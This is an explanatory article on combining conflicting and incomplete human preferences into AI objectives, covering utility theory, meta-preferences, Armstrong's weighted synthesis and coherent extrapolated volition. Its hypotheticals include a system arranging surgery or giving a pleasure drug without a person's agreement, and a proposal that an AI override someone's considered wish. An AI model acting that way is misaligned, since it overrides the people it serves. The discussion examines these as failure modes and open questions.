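# Combining conflicting and incomplete human preferences into a single objective for AI systems

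## What has to be combined, and what counts as a single output

Preference aggregation means combining several preferences, from one person or many, into one result that can guide action. Economists, voting theorists and moral philosophers worked on the problem long before computer scientists did. It entered AI research because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs an objective, and people's wants do not come as a single objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's usual approach, which is to treat values as preferences, represent the preferences with one numerical function, and have the system maximise it. The paper rejects much of this approach, partly because human preferences have gaps and shift with context.

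A person likes bacon and also wants to be slim. She has never thought about liposuction and has no opinion on it. She also wishes she cared less about how she looks. An AI system that plans her meals and advises her on health has to recommend something definite, and four features of her preferences make that hard.

A woman who sincerely wants both to eat bacon and to be slim has conflicting preferences, because more bacon usually means being less slim. Each is a partial preference, which compares options along one axis with everything else held fixed. She prefers bacon to no bacon, and being slim to being heavy. She can hold both preferences comfortably until she has to choose a breakfast that takes both into account.

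Her preferences are also incomplete, since they don't cover liposuction. This gap matters because the operation would let her eat bacon and still be slim, so an adviser who took her silence for consent would book the surgery.

Her preferences may also change over time. A few months of dieting may weaken her wish to be slim, or she may reach her target weight and find no satisfaction in it. The system has to serve either the preferences she has now or those she will have when she lives with the result.

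Finally, the wish to care less about her looks is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, how much they should count, or how they should be combined. She would like her weight to matter less to her, which is different from wanting to be heavy.

### Preference relations and utility functions

A preference evaluates one item relative to another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, whereas a single thing can be judged good on its own. A person's comparisons over a set of options make up her preference relation, which is defined using the basic comparison "X is at least as preferred as Y". She strictly prefers X to Y if this holds but the reverse does not, and she is indifferent between them if both hold.

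Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, one is at least as preferred as the other. They are transitive if, whenever X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, X is also at least as preferred as Z.

Having no view is easy to confuse with indifference, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses "souring" to tell them apart. A souring of an option is certainly worse in some respect the person cares about, and otherwise the same. If the dieter were indifferent between surgery and no surgery, adding a $10 fee to the surgery would make her prefer no surgery. If she has no view, she would still have none after the fee was added.

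A utility function, as economists now use the term, represents a person's preferences by assigning one number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Early economists took utility to be pleasure and derived preferences from it. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough and that social scientists should make do with comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument made preference the fundamental notion.

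The numbers do more than order outcomes, because they also settle choices between gambles. Under expected utility theory, a person finds gamble X at least as preferred as gamble Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o, p_X(o) is its probability under X, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose coffee has utility 10, tea 6 and water 0. A coin flip between coffee and water is then worth 5, and the person should take the tea. Had tea been worth 4, she should take the coin flip, although her ranking of the three drinks would be the same. The scale itself is arbitrary. The numbers 120, 80 and 20 describe the same preferences as 10, 6 and 0, so nobody can add two people's utilities before fixing a common scale.

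For gambles with finitely many outcomes, four conditions together guarantee that such a function exists: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options, at the same probability, does not change the preference between them. Continuity requires that if X is preferred to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is preferred to Y and another is less preferred than Y, which rules out infinitely large gaps. The dieter's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them as they stand. Any function a system ends up with for her includes rankings that are missing from her preferences and that someone or something had to supply.

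### The money pump

The best-known argument for these conditions concerns cyclic preferences, and Gustafsson retells it through an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The candidate would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C) because it pays a lot more, so he pays the dean $20 to switch. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, so he pays another $20. For the same reason he prefers A to B, and he pays a third $20 to switch again. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

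No single step looks foolish. The candidate goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, and these two sensible criteria lead him to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Even with an honest dean, he would have difficulty choosing from all three contracts at once. The natural rule would be to take a contract to which he prefers no other, but for each contract there is another he prefers.

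A well-known weakness of the story is that a candidate who knew the dean's whole plan could foresee where paying the first $20 would lead and refuse to pay. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version, but constructs others that he argues work even against someone who looks ahead. He uses such arguments to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, and concedes that his case for continuity is close to, but not quite, an argument of this kind.

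Incomplete preferences are open to a milder form of the trap. Someone who holds A, and has no view on how A compares with B, may accept B in exchange. If she also has no view on how B compares with a slightly worse version of A, she may then trade B for that, ending up with a worse version of what she started with. Nothing forces her to make either trade, so an exploiter could not count on her making them. Gustafsson nonetheless argues that the first trade is irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a rational agent need not satisfy expected utility theory, and that designers could build AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent without fitting any single utility function.

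### Preferences about preferences

The usual vocabulary for the dieter's wish to care less comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. As Sider summarizes it in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

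Frankfurt argues by comparing two drug addicts who both crave the drug. One wants not to be moved by the craving but gives in to it anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", does not care which of his desires he acts on. A wanton can have conflicting desires and reason well about how to satisfy them, but he never considers which of them should move him. A meal planner that went only by the strength of the dieter's cravings would be treating her as a wanton.

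Appealing to second-order desires does not guarantee an answer, though. Frankfurt also considered a person whose second-order desires conflict, so that he cannot prefer some of his first-order desires over the rest. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, reads this as a threat to the person's identity, since on Frankfurt's implicit account we are the coherent structure of our own desires. An aggregation procedure that uses second-order preferences to resolve conflicts among first-order ones would then have to resolve conflicts among the second-order preferences too.

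Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a logical form. Jeffrey (1974), in *Preference among Preferences*, treated preference as a connective between sentences, so that a sentence reporting a preference can itself stand on either side of the connective. Let B be "I eat bacon" and S "I skip it". The dieter may satisfy both of these:

B pref S

(S pref B) pref (B pref S)

She prefers eating the bacon, but she would prefer to be someone who preferred skipping it. These preferences do not contradict each other, because the first compares actions and the second compares preferences she could have.

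Amartya Sen approached higher-order preferences from economics and ranked whole preference orderings. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, Sen (1974) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. A prisoner with selfish preferences can still judge that a less selfish ordering would be better to have. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) used this idea to criticise economists' habit of using a single ordering to represent a person's welfare, choices and moral judgements.

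Sen's attack rests on a distinction between sympathy and commitment. You act from sympathy if you try to stop another person's torture because hearing about it makes you ill. You act from commitment if the torture doesn't affect your own welfare but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, and your choice then no longer tracks your welfare. John Harsanyi had already given each person two preference orderings, one ethical and one personal. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen objected that two orderings do not tell anyone what to choose when they conflict, and proposed "rankings of preference rankings" instead. The same commentary gives the example of someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more." She ranks an ordering that puts the vegetarian dish first above the ordering she has, and may choose that dish because of this wish alone.

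Nobody has the full ranking of rankings that Sen's version requires, because three meals allow six strict orderings and ten allow more than three and a half million. People instead make scattered remarks like the dieter's. Sen also tied his rankings to moral judgement, while Frankfurt warned that a second-order volition need not express any moral stance. The dieter, for example, may think vanity is wrong or may only be tired of it.

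Sen argued that observed choices alone cannot show how far people act from commitment, and that learning this also requires introspection and discussion. If he is right, a system that learns only from what people do will miss some of what they would want it to know.

### Two ways of going round in circles

A ranking cycle is a result in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. The dean's candidate has one, even though his preferences are completely stable.

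Meta-preferences make a different failure possible. Suppose the dieter thinks she should enjoy her food and ignore her ideals of discipline, but also thinks she should live by discipline and ignore her appetite. Both preferences start with a weight of 1, where a weight is a number for how strongly she holds a preference relative to her others. Each implies that the other should have no weight, so a procedure that applies both at once cuts both weights to 0. At 0, neither can reduce the other, so both return to 1 in the next round. The weights alternate between 0 and 1 for as long as the procedure runs. This is a revision cycle, in which preferences keep changing each other's weights and no final weights emerge.

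A ranking cycle and a revision cycle can each occur without the other. The dieter's weights need not produce a cycle among her options in any given round, and the candidate's cycle involves no revision. Fixing a ranking cycle requires some way of dropping or overriding a comparison, while fixing a revision cycle requires a procedure that settles. For the dieter, it would be enough to update the two weights one after the other, since the process then stops with one at 1 and the other at 0. But whichever weight is updated first ends at 0, and the order of updates is a poor basis for deciding how she should live.

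### One person or many

Everything so far has concerned a single person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish single-principal alignment, where an AI system serves one person, from multi-principal alignment, where it serves several. Most economic theory of aggregation deals with several people. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators*, economists since Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 have usually framed aggregation as the search for a rule that turns everyone's rankings of the same alternatives into a social preference or a social choice.

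The two problems share much of their formal structure. Gustafsson cites a 1954 example from Kenneth May of a person who judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two. This person's preferences can form a cycle, just as a majority vote among three people can.

Conflicts within one person differ from conflicts between people in who has the authority to settle them. If a dieter wishes she cared less about her looks, there is some reason to weigh that wish against her vanity, because both are hers. There is much less reason to weigh her neighbour's wish that she cared less. A single person can also be asked again, while a group must first decide who belongs to it. This distinction is less clear over time, because the dieter today and the dieter in twenty years may disagree as sharply as two strangers, and only the present one can be asked.

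### What a procedure can return

An aggregation rule is a procedure that combines several preferences, from one person or many, into a single result. That result can take several forms, some of which commit a system to much more than others.

Of the possible outputs, a utility function commits the system to the most. With coffee at 10, tea at 6 and water at 0, a system can evaluate any gamble over the three drinks and work out how much risk of getting water to accept for a chance of coffee. A ranking gives only the order, which is enough to serve the best available drink but not to decide whether such a risk is worth taking. A ranking may also be partial, leaving some pairs uncompared. A single choice, such as "coffee", gives even less information and doesn't indicate what to serve when the coffee runs out.

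The output can also be a probability distribution over choices. If seven people in ten want coffee and three want tea, a system could serve coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time. The minority then sometimes gets tea, which it never would if the system always served coffee, but the system acts differently on different occasions even when the situation is the same.

The result can also be a trained model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human comparisons between AI responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then train the AI system to produce responses that score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this method assumes that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. The reward model also scores responses that no person compared, so it fills gaps in people's preferences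 whether or not anyone intended this.

There are four main views on how to get from preferences to a result. Proponents of weighted synthesis give each preference a weight, adjust the weights according to meta-preferences, and add everything up into one utility function. Those who favour idealised reflection use what people would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or longer thought. Advocates of voting rules treat people, or competing considerations within one person, as voters and use an election method to decide. Others would have the system act without ranking every option or resolving every disagreement.

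## Building one utility function from a person's weighted preferences

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to turn one person's preferences into a utility function, even when those preferences conflict or are incomplete. He published a first formalism in 2018 and a fuller research agenda in 2019. Both start from a negative result about what an AI system can learn by watching people.

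### Why behaviour is not enough

One way to learn what the dieter wants is to watch what she does. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers record someone's behaviour and compute which reward function, a score for actions in given circumstances, would explain it. To do this, they must make an assumption about how well the person pursues her goals, usually that she chooses optimally apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, so it would be better to learn her goals and her errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal both.

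They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and weakness of will. Together these produce her policy π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

Even if an AI system knows a person's policy π perfectly, every reward function is compatible with π under some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. For example, a dieter who eats bacon every morning may love bacon and choose well, may want above all to be slim but lack willpower, or may hate bacon and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Observing more of her breakfasts won't help the system distinguish these explanations, since it can already predict what she will eat.

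Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation of a person's behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner outputs her behaviour anyway. In another, she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do whatever she does. A sensible explanation needs more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what she will pay for wine less.

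Even a sensible explanation of her behaviour has an equally simple opposite, in which the signs of her reward function and her planner are both reversed. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour stays the same. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants bacon or wants to avoid it.

The argument about reversed signs is a proof, given a programming language in which such operations are short. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments, such as the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple model of human rationality. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed signs would still be a problem. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the situation with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either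 theory, but an AI system acting for the dieter would serve bacon under one explanation and throw it away under the other.

People nevertheless infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system also needs some of these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

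### Partial preferences and one-step hypotheticals

Armstrong's own normative assumption is that preferences lie in people's mental models, where a person imagines how something could go and judges one version better than another. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema. Her judgement is a partial preference because her model contains only the film, herself and whether the friend is there. Armstrong's programme builds the utility function from these partial preferences.

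Mental models offer a way around the impossibility result because they are inside a person's head, while the theorem concerns only her behaviour. Two people who behave identically could still have different preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that he chose this definition of preferences and that no fact about brains requires it. He supports it by pointing out that people who knowingly lie about what they want are modelling one thing and saying another. The definition also explains why people's statements are poor evidence of their preferences when they have a reason to lie, and why their choices are poor evidence when they reason badly.

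To read a person's mental model, an AI system has to work out what the model's parts stand for. Armstrong would test such an interpretation by its predictions. If a pattern of neural firing stands for a rabbit, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. He expects this half of the programme to depend heavily on neuroscience. He considers it more important than the rules for combining preferences, though people tend to have stronger opinions about those rules.

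At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind, so the system must ask her questions or predict how she would answer them. But a question can create a new preference. Armstrong therefore relies on one-step hypotheticals, which are brief questions that depart only slightly from her actual situation and don't lead her through a long chain of reasoning. Asking "Would you rather have eggs than bacon today?" would qualify, but asking about surgery after a twenty-minute lecture on body image would not. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because the concepts people use to answer may no longer fit.

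### From many comparisons to one function

Each partial preference has a weight, which in the 2018 formalism runs from 0 to 100. The system groups similar preferences and generalises each group to situations the person has never considered. A reluctance to walk down a dark alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The generalised preference then applies to every situation, but it still reflects only that one criterion.

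Armstrong at first expected standard machine learning to handle this step. A critic asked how a system could generalise a preference for positive conscious experiences when nobody can tell which physical systems have them. Armstrong agreed that existing methods could not do this.

After putting the preferences on a common scale, the system adds them up. Armstrong chose addition as the default because preferences rarely oppose each other exactly, so there is usually some compromise with a high total. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

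The 2018 version handles approval and disapproval through endorsements. Let w(v) be the weight of a preference v, and let e(v, R) be its endorsement of a reward R, a number between -1 and 1. The coefficient of each reward is then

c(R) = max(0, Σ w(v) · e(v, R)),

where the sum runs over all the person's preferences, and the utility function is

U = Σ c(R) · R,

where the sum runs over all the rewards.

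Because of the floor at zero, the formula treats not caring about one's weight differently from wanting to be heavy. Wanting to be heavy counts as a positive endorsement of a separate reward, the opposite of slimness. Not caring counts as a negative endorsement of slimness, which can cancel a desire to be slim but cannot reverse it.

Silence needs separate treatment, since a person who has never thought about something gives it a weight of zero. For these cases Armstrong uses the weight she would give it later, averaged over possible futures. He counts only futures in which she forms an opinion and in which the AI system has not steered her towards one. Let p(h) be the probability of such a future h, and w(v, t, h) the weight she gives v at time t in that future. The forecast weight is

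W(v) = Σ p(h) · [∫ γᵗ w(v, t, h) dt / ∫ γᵗ dt],

where the sum runs over the admitted futures and γ is a discount factor, for which he suggests 0.999 per day. At that rate an opinion she holds in 693 days counts about half as much as one she holds today.

Armstrong uses the forecast for settled preferences too, because people can be wrong about what they want. If the dieter is likely to become slim and find no satisfaction in it, slimness gets a low forecast weight, while the health or status she hoped to gain from it may keep a high one. The same averaging lowers the weight of slimness if she will find dieting unpleasant and give up. The formula does not distinguish this from any other change of mind, though she might regard it as a defeat.

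### The bacon case with numbers

Armstrong used bacon and slimness as an example but gave few numbers, so the forecast weights here are invented. A dieter gives bacon a weight of 40 and slimness a weight of 60. She also holds, with weight 20, the view "I'm not worried about my weight", which has an endorsement of -1 for slimness. This lowers the coefficient of slimness to 40. If she held the view with weight 80, the coefficient would fall only to 0, not to -20.

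If she always indulges, she gets the full bacon reward and none of the slimness reward, for a score of 40. If she never indulges, she gets the reverse, also 40. Suppose eating bacon only at weekends would give her 70% of each reward. This compromise would score 28 + 28 = 56, the highest of the three, without any special rule in its favour.

Liposuction, assumed here to be free and safe, would let her have both rewards in full. She has no view on it yet. Suppose a wish to avoid it would have weight 30 in half of the fairly conducted futures and 0 in the rest, for an average of 15. Bacon with surgery then scores 40 + 40 - 15 = 65, the highest of any option.

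Her view of the operation depends largely on how she first hears about it. Armstrong imagines two descriptions, one beginning "lazy people can cheat by..." and the other "efficient people can optimise by...". The first would turn her against surgery, while the second would leave her with no objection. If she hears each description in half of her possible futures, the scores under each are as follows.

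| Option | "Efficient" description only (0) | Average of both (15) | "Lazy" description only (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No bacon | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bacon at weekends | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Bacon every day, with surgery | 80 | 65 | 50 |

With only the "lazy" description, weekend bacon scores higher than surgery. Averaging stops the system from choosing the most convenient description, but someone must still decide how often each one occurs in a fair future. If 80% of the futures contained the "lazy" description, the wish to avoid surgery would count as 24 and the two best options would tie at 56. Armstrong called defining these futures vitally important and admitted that he had not yet worked out how to do it.

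The 2019 agenda relies less on forecasts. It focuses on the person's preferences at one time, or over a short period, and uses one-step hypotheticals to fill the gaps. Framing is still a problem, because the way a one-step question describes liposuction can affect the answer.

### Identity preferences and the smooth minimum

Armstrong treats preferences about oneself differently from preferences about the world. Wanting to understand black holes, for example, is a preference about one's own identity, and other people understanding them would not satisfy it. He considers identity preferences more fragile, and he worries that adding them up would let a large gain on one make up for the near-total loss of another.

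By default he therefore combines them with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest value in a set but changes gradually. One common version for two values a and b is

-ln(e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman wants to be a good friend and to understand black holes. If she devotes herself to physics, she scores 10 on understanding and 1 on friendship. If she divides her time, she scores 5 on each. Adding the scores ranks physics higher, 11 to 10, but the smooth minimum ranks dividing her time higher, about 4.3 to 1.0.

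Armstrong later came to see both rules, adding and taking a minimum, as guesses about something that a system should measure. In a post on the *relative exchange rate between preferences*, he wrote that the ideal is to copy how people actually trade off their preferences, without deciding in advance how they do it. A system would have to ask how much of one thing a person would give up for another, including in circumstances far from their present ones, and then fit a general formula that smooths out the noise. He also uses universal moral principles there to limit what the formula may allow in extreme cases. This approach makes the choice between the two rules partly empirical, but it requires asking people about situations in which Armstrong trusts their answers less.

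### What meta-preferences can change

Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences. If the dieter's wish to care less about her looks has weight 10 and fully opposes her wish to be slim, the weight on being slim falls from 60 to 50. A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. For example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

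For this to work, each meta-preference should refer only to preferences below it. The 2018 version allowed preferences to refer to one another and averaged the result over every order in which they could be applied.

Some meta-preferences concern the method itself. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more, or want the method to favour simple preferences. In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong treats rationality in the same way, as one means of resolving contradictions that people may value to different degrees. People who can't find the flaw in an argument do not always change their views, and he thinks this is often a good thing, particularly if they are not very good at reasoning.

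In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong applied the whole procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has separate, slightly inconsistent preferences about where each object should go. The strength of each preference varies with the wording of the question, so each has an average weight and a standard deviation.

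The robot had no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one on the floor, so Armstrong's default rule gave belt positions and floor positions the same average value. Some belt positions then had positive value, although the robot's only preference about the belt concerned eggs moving along it. Armstrong called these values odd, and they disappeared only because he had also given the robot a meta-preference that nothing except the bins should matter. A person whose missing preferences produced similar oddities might have no meta-preference to remove them.

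Another of the robot's meta-preferences reduces each weight by its standard deviation, so that unsteady preferences count for less. This seems reasonable, but it would eliminate the dieter's objection to liposuction. The objection has weight 30 under one description and 0 under the other, so its average and standard deviation are both 15, and subtracting one from the other leaves 0. Bacon with surgery would then score 80, because her uncertainty about the operation would have removed the only term against it.

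The exercise also doesn't test the method on preferences that a system had to extract from someone, though it does show that the steps fit together. Armstrong invented the robot because he could find no existing machine-learning agent that was transparent enough, and he assumed that a learning algorithm would correctly identify unimportant differences as noise.

### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong openly acknowledges that many of the choices in the procedure could have been made differently. He aims for an adequate synthesis, one that reaches a definite answer and respects most of what the person wants. He thinks people who look for an elegant solution usually either discard most human values, for example by reducing everything to pleasure, or analyse one tiny part of the problem very thoroughly.

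He makes a related complaint about reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences fully agree after she has revised them. He told the Future of Life Institute that someone with no preferences at all would already be in equilibrium. Because equilibrium requires only this agreement, a person could end up arbitrarily far from where she started. He wants the result to be consistent and also close to her starting point.

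An uncomfortable result of this closeness is that the synthesis does not correct bad character, though it does correct mistakes of fact. A cruel person would get a cruel utility function unless his own meta-preferences opposed the cruelty. But if a man wanted to marry someone only because he wrongly expected it to make him happy, the synthesis would take his wish for happiness into account and discourage the marriage.

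Adequacy is a reasonable aim only if small errors in the weights don't lead to terrible outcomes. Armstrong thinks disaster is most likely if some preferences get too much priority over others. His main safeguard is to include all of the person's preferences, even strong and very general ones such as "don't kill everyone". If a bad generalisation of the person's views on pain and autonomy began to favour killing people, this preference would count against doing so.

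A smaller version of the safeguard could protect the dieter. Suppose she strongly prefers that nobody operate on her without her clear agreement, and we give this preference a made-up weight of 90. Surgery that the system arranged based only on its forecast would score 65 - 90 = -25, while surgery she had agreed to would still score 65.

Armstrong also expects the synthesis to remain safe even when it is quite approximate. For example, ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain would obviously violate most people's preferences, so a very intelligent system could recognise that. But this argument only holds if the system is already trying to work out what the synthesis would produce. If engineers compute a flawed utility function first and then give it to an AI system to maximise, the system may understand perfectly well that people would hate the result and have no reason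 to act differently.

### Hand-built parts or learned ones

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher sympathetic to the programme, objected in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) that Armstrong designs by hand what a system should learn. He pointed to image recognition, where researchers spent years building features that people could understand, until far larger models with more computing power and almost no hand-designed features did better. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this pattern the "bitter lesson". Steiner also compared Armstrong to an engineer who designs a dam before learning how water, steel and concrete behave.

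In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong replies that the bitter lesson applies where researchers can recognise success. They can check whether a program won the game or labelled the picture correctly, and drop any hand-built part that makes it worse. They cannot check a synthesis of a person's preferences this way, because nobody has a list of that person's true preferences to compare it with. He says he adds constraints to rule out disasters that more data would not rule out, such as oversimplifying what people value.

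The theorem about planners and rewards supports him on this point, because it implies that some of the information has to come from outside the data. Steiner largely agrees. In the discussion below his post, another commenter argued that better general-purpose learning would solve most of the problem. Steiner replied that training data never determine how to generalise beyond them, and that people would have to work hard to pick out human values from the possible generalisations. For example, someone who wants to be healthy in the everyday sense might accept becoming a cyborg, but a system that had learned her preference as a description of her organs would refuse.

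Armstrong and Steiner still differ on where that human work should go. Armstrong puts it into defining categories, such as identity preferences, and rules for combining them. Steiner would put it into finding out how a system can learn to describe people at the level where they have values, which is more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. He argues that a model trained only to predict people would tend towards lower-level descriptions as it improved, and could stop representing their values altogether. Armstrong's categories would not prevent this, because using them requires a system that can already recognise a preference.

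Steiner is also wary of meta-preferences about reasoning, because people often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. A comment on the toy model raises a more basic problem with the weights, which is that people find it hard to use one scale consistently when things differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and may not notice when they fail. If the dieter's 40 and 60 came from such answers, the error would carry through to everything calculated from them.

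### Terms that swamp the rest

A weighted sum has no built-in limit on how much one term can contribute. Suppose the system measures the bacon reward by how much pleasure the dieter gets from eating, and finds a drug that makes the pleasure ten times as intense. The bacon term rises from 40 to 400. Her preference against treatment without her agreement, at 90, is now too small to stop the system from giving her the drug, although she may hold that preference as firmly as before. The weights were right, but the system was wrong to equate bacon with the pleasure of eating it.

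Armstrong has several partial answers. A scale with a fixed maximum would cap the bacon term, the smooth minimum would limit how much a gain on one identity preference could add to total utility, and lower weights for extreme situations would make the drug less attractive. A cautious system could also avoid situations in which it no longer knows how the person's concepts apply. He gives the sorting robot a button that stops strange objects from arriving on the belt, and shows that pressing it can be worthwhile if possible losses count for more than possible gains. Each of these helps only if the system detects that something has gone wrong, and it may classify a drug that makes breakfast delicious as ordinary.

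### Whether the output should be a utility function

Armstrong chose utility functions mainly because he expects other kinds of preferences to change under pressure, as people notice that their inconsistency makes them lose out. He would rather settle on an adequate function at the start than leave the result of those changes to chance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such functions don't account for the possibility that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. If the dieter's pleasure in food and her self-respect have no common measure, the weights of 40 and 60 don't measure anything she has, and the total of 65 is an artefact of the method.

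Armstrong answers that utility functions are flexible enough to represent almost any behaviour. A function could assign 1 to obeying every moral rule and 0 to breaking any of them, and a system that maximised it would act much like a person who follows rules. Another could depend on the order in which someone encountered her options. He concedes that such functions may lack the properties that usually make utility functions useful. Their flexibility answers the worry that a utility function must be crude, but not the objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a person may have no ranking of her options when two values conflict, because a function that reproduces what she does still ranks them.

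### Armstrong's estimate and later work

Armstrong estimated about a 10% chance that this programme could produce a safe AI system, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. He argued that fully aligning an AI system with human values would require solving most of the same problems, directly or indirectly.

He told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that the first three defects are relatively easy to deal with but the fourth is hard. For example, when a dubious leader wins an election and begins to act like an autocrat, citizens may not know whether to treat him as a tyrant to resist or as a bad government to vote out, because their existing preferences concern cases that fit one description or the other.

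The toy robot has the same problem when it encounters a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, treat it as partly red, or start a new bin for objects in between. All three policies fit its earlier preferences. Armstrong later centred his work at Aligned AI, a company he co-founded, on this problem. He called it concept extrapolation, meaning how a system should extend a concept or goal from cases where people understand it to cases they have never encountered.

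## Relying on what people would want after reflection

Armstrong's synthesis stays close to the preferences a person has now. Others would settle the dieter's conflict over bacon and her silence about surgery by asking what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it properly. They treat her present preferences as evidence, often poor evidence, of this idealised preference.

Simple cases make the view attractive. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes a thirsty person who would stop wanting the liquid in a glass on learning that it was poison, and an onlooker who would stop wanting to see a man hanged on learning that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases, the information seems to improve the person's desires. Disputes begin when reflection has to do more than correct a factual mistake.

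### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal of this kind for AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. Fred has decided on box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition. To find it, a helper takes a model of Fred's mind, changes something in it (here, his belief about the boxes), and works out what the changed Fred would choose.

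A very powerful AI system would do this for all of humanity, with larger changes. The people in its model would know more, think faster (which for Yudkowsky includes thinking more cleverly), and be more like the people they wish they were. They would also have "grown up farther together". The model therefore has to include how they argue with and influence each other, since a person who had made all her decisions alone would be a poor guide.

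The condition about who people wish they were brings meta-preferences into the procedure. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, he would be horrified by his earlier decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Similarly, for the dieter who wishes she cared less about her looks, the system would estimate what she would choose if she already cared as little as she would like to, whereas Armstrong's sum lowers the weight of slimness.

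Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to describe how reliable an extrapolation is. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. If Fred picks box A because he wants a diamond that is actually in box B, the distance is short because he would accept box B at once. A volition at a long distance would be incomprehensible to him.

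Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short way beyond what they currently want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, because people extrapolate each other badly and like to interfere in others' lives for those others' own good. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same limit to AI systems. He thinks that giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, and then grants it anyway, would hardly differ from killing him. The exemption matters because it allows a machine to do for everyone what he thinks nobody should do for a friend. It is defensible only if the machine extrapolates much better than people do and doesn't share their tendency to interfere.

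### Where extrapolated wishes disagree

A wish is "coherent" in Yudkowsky's sense if many people's extrapolated selves strongly share it, with little muddle or spread, and few strongly oppose it. This differs from a majority vote because strength and clarity count. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That chance would be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

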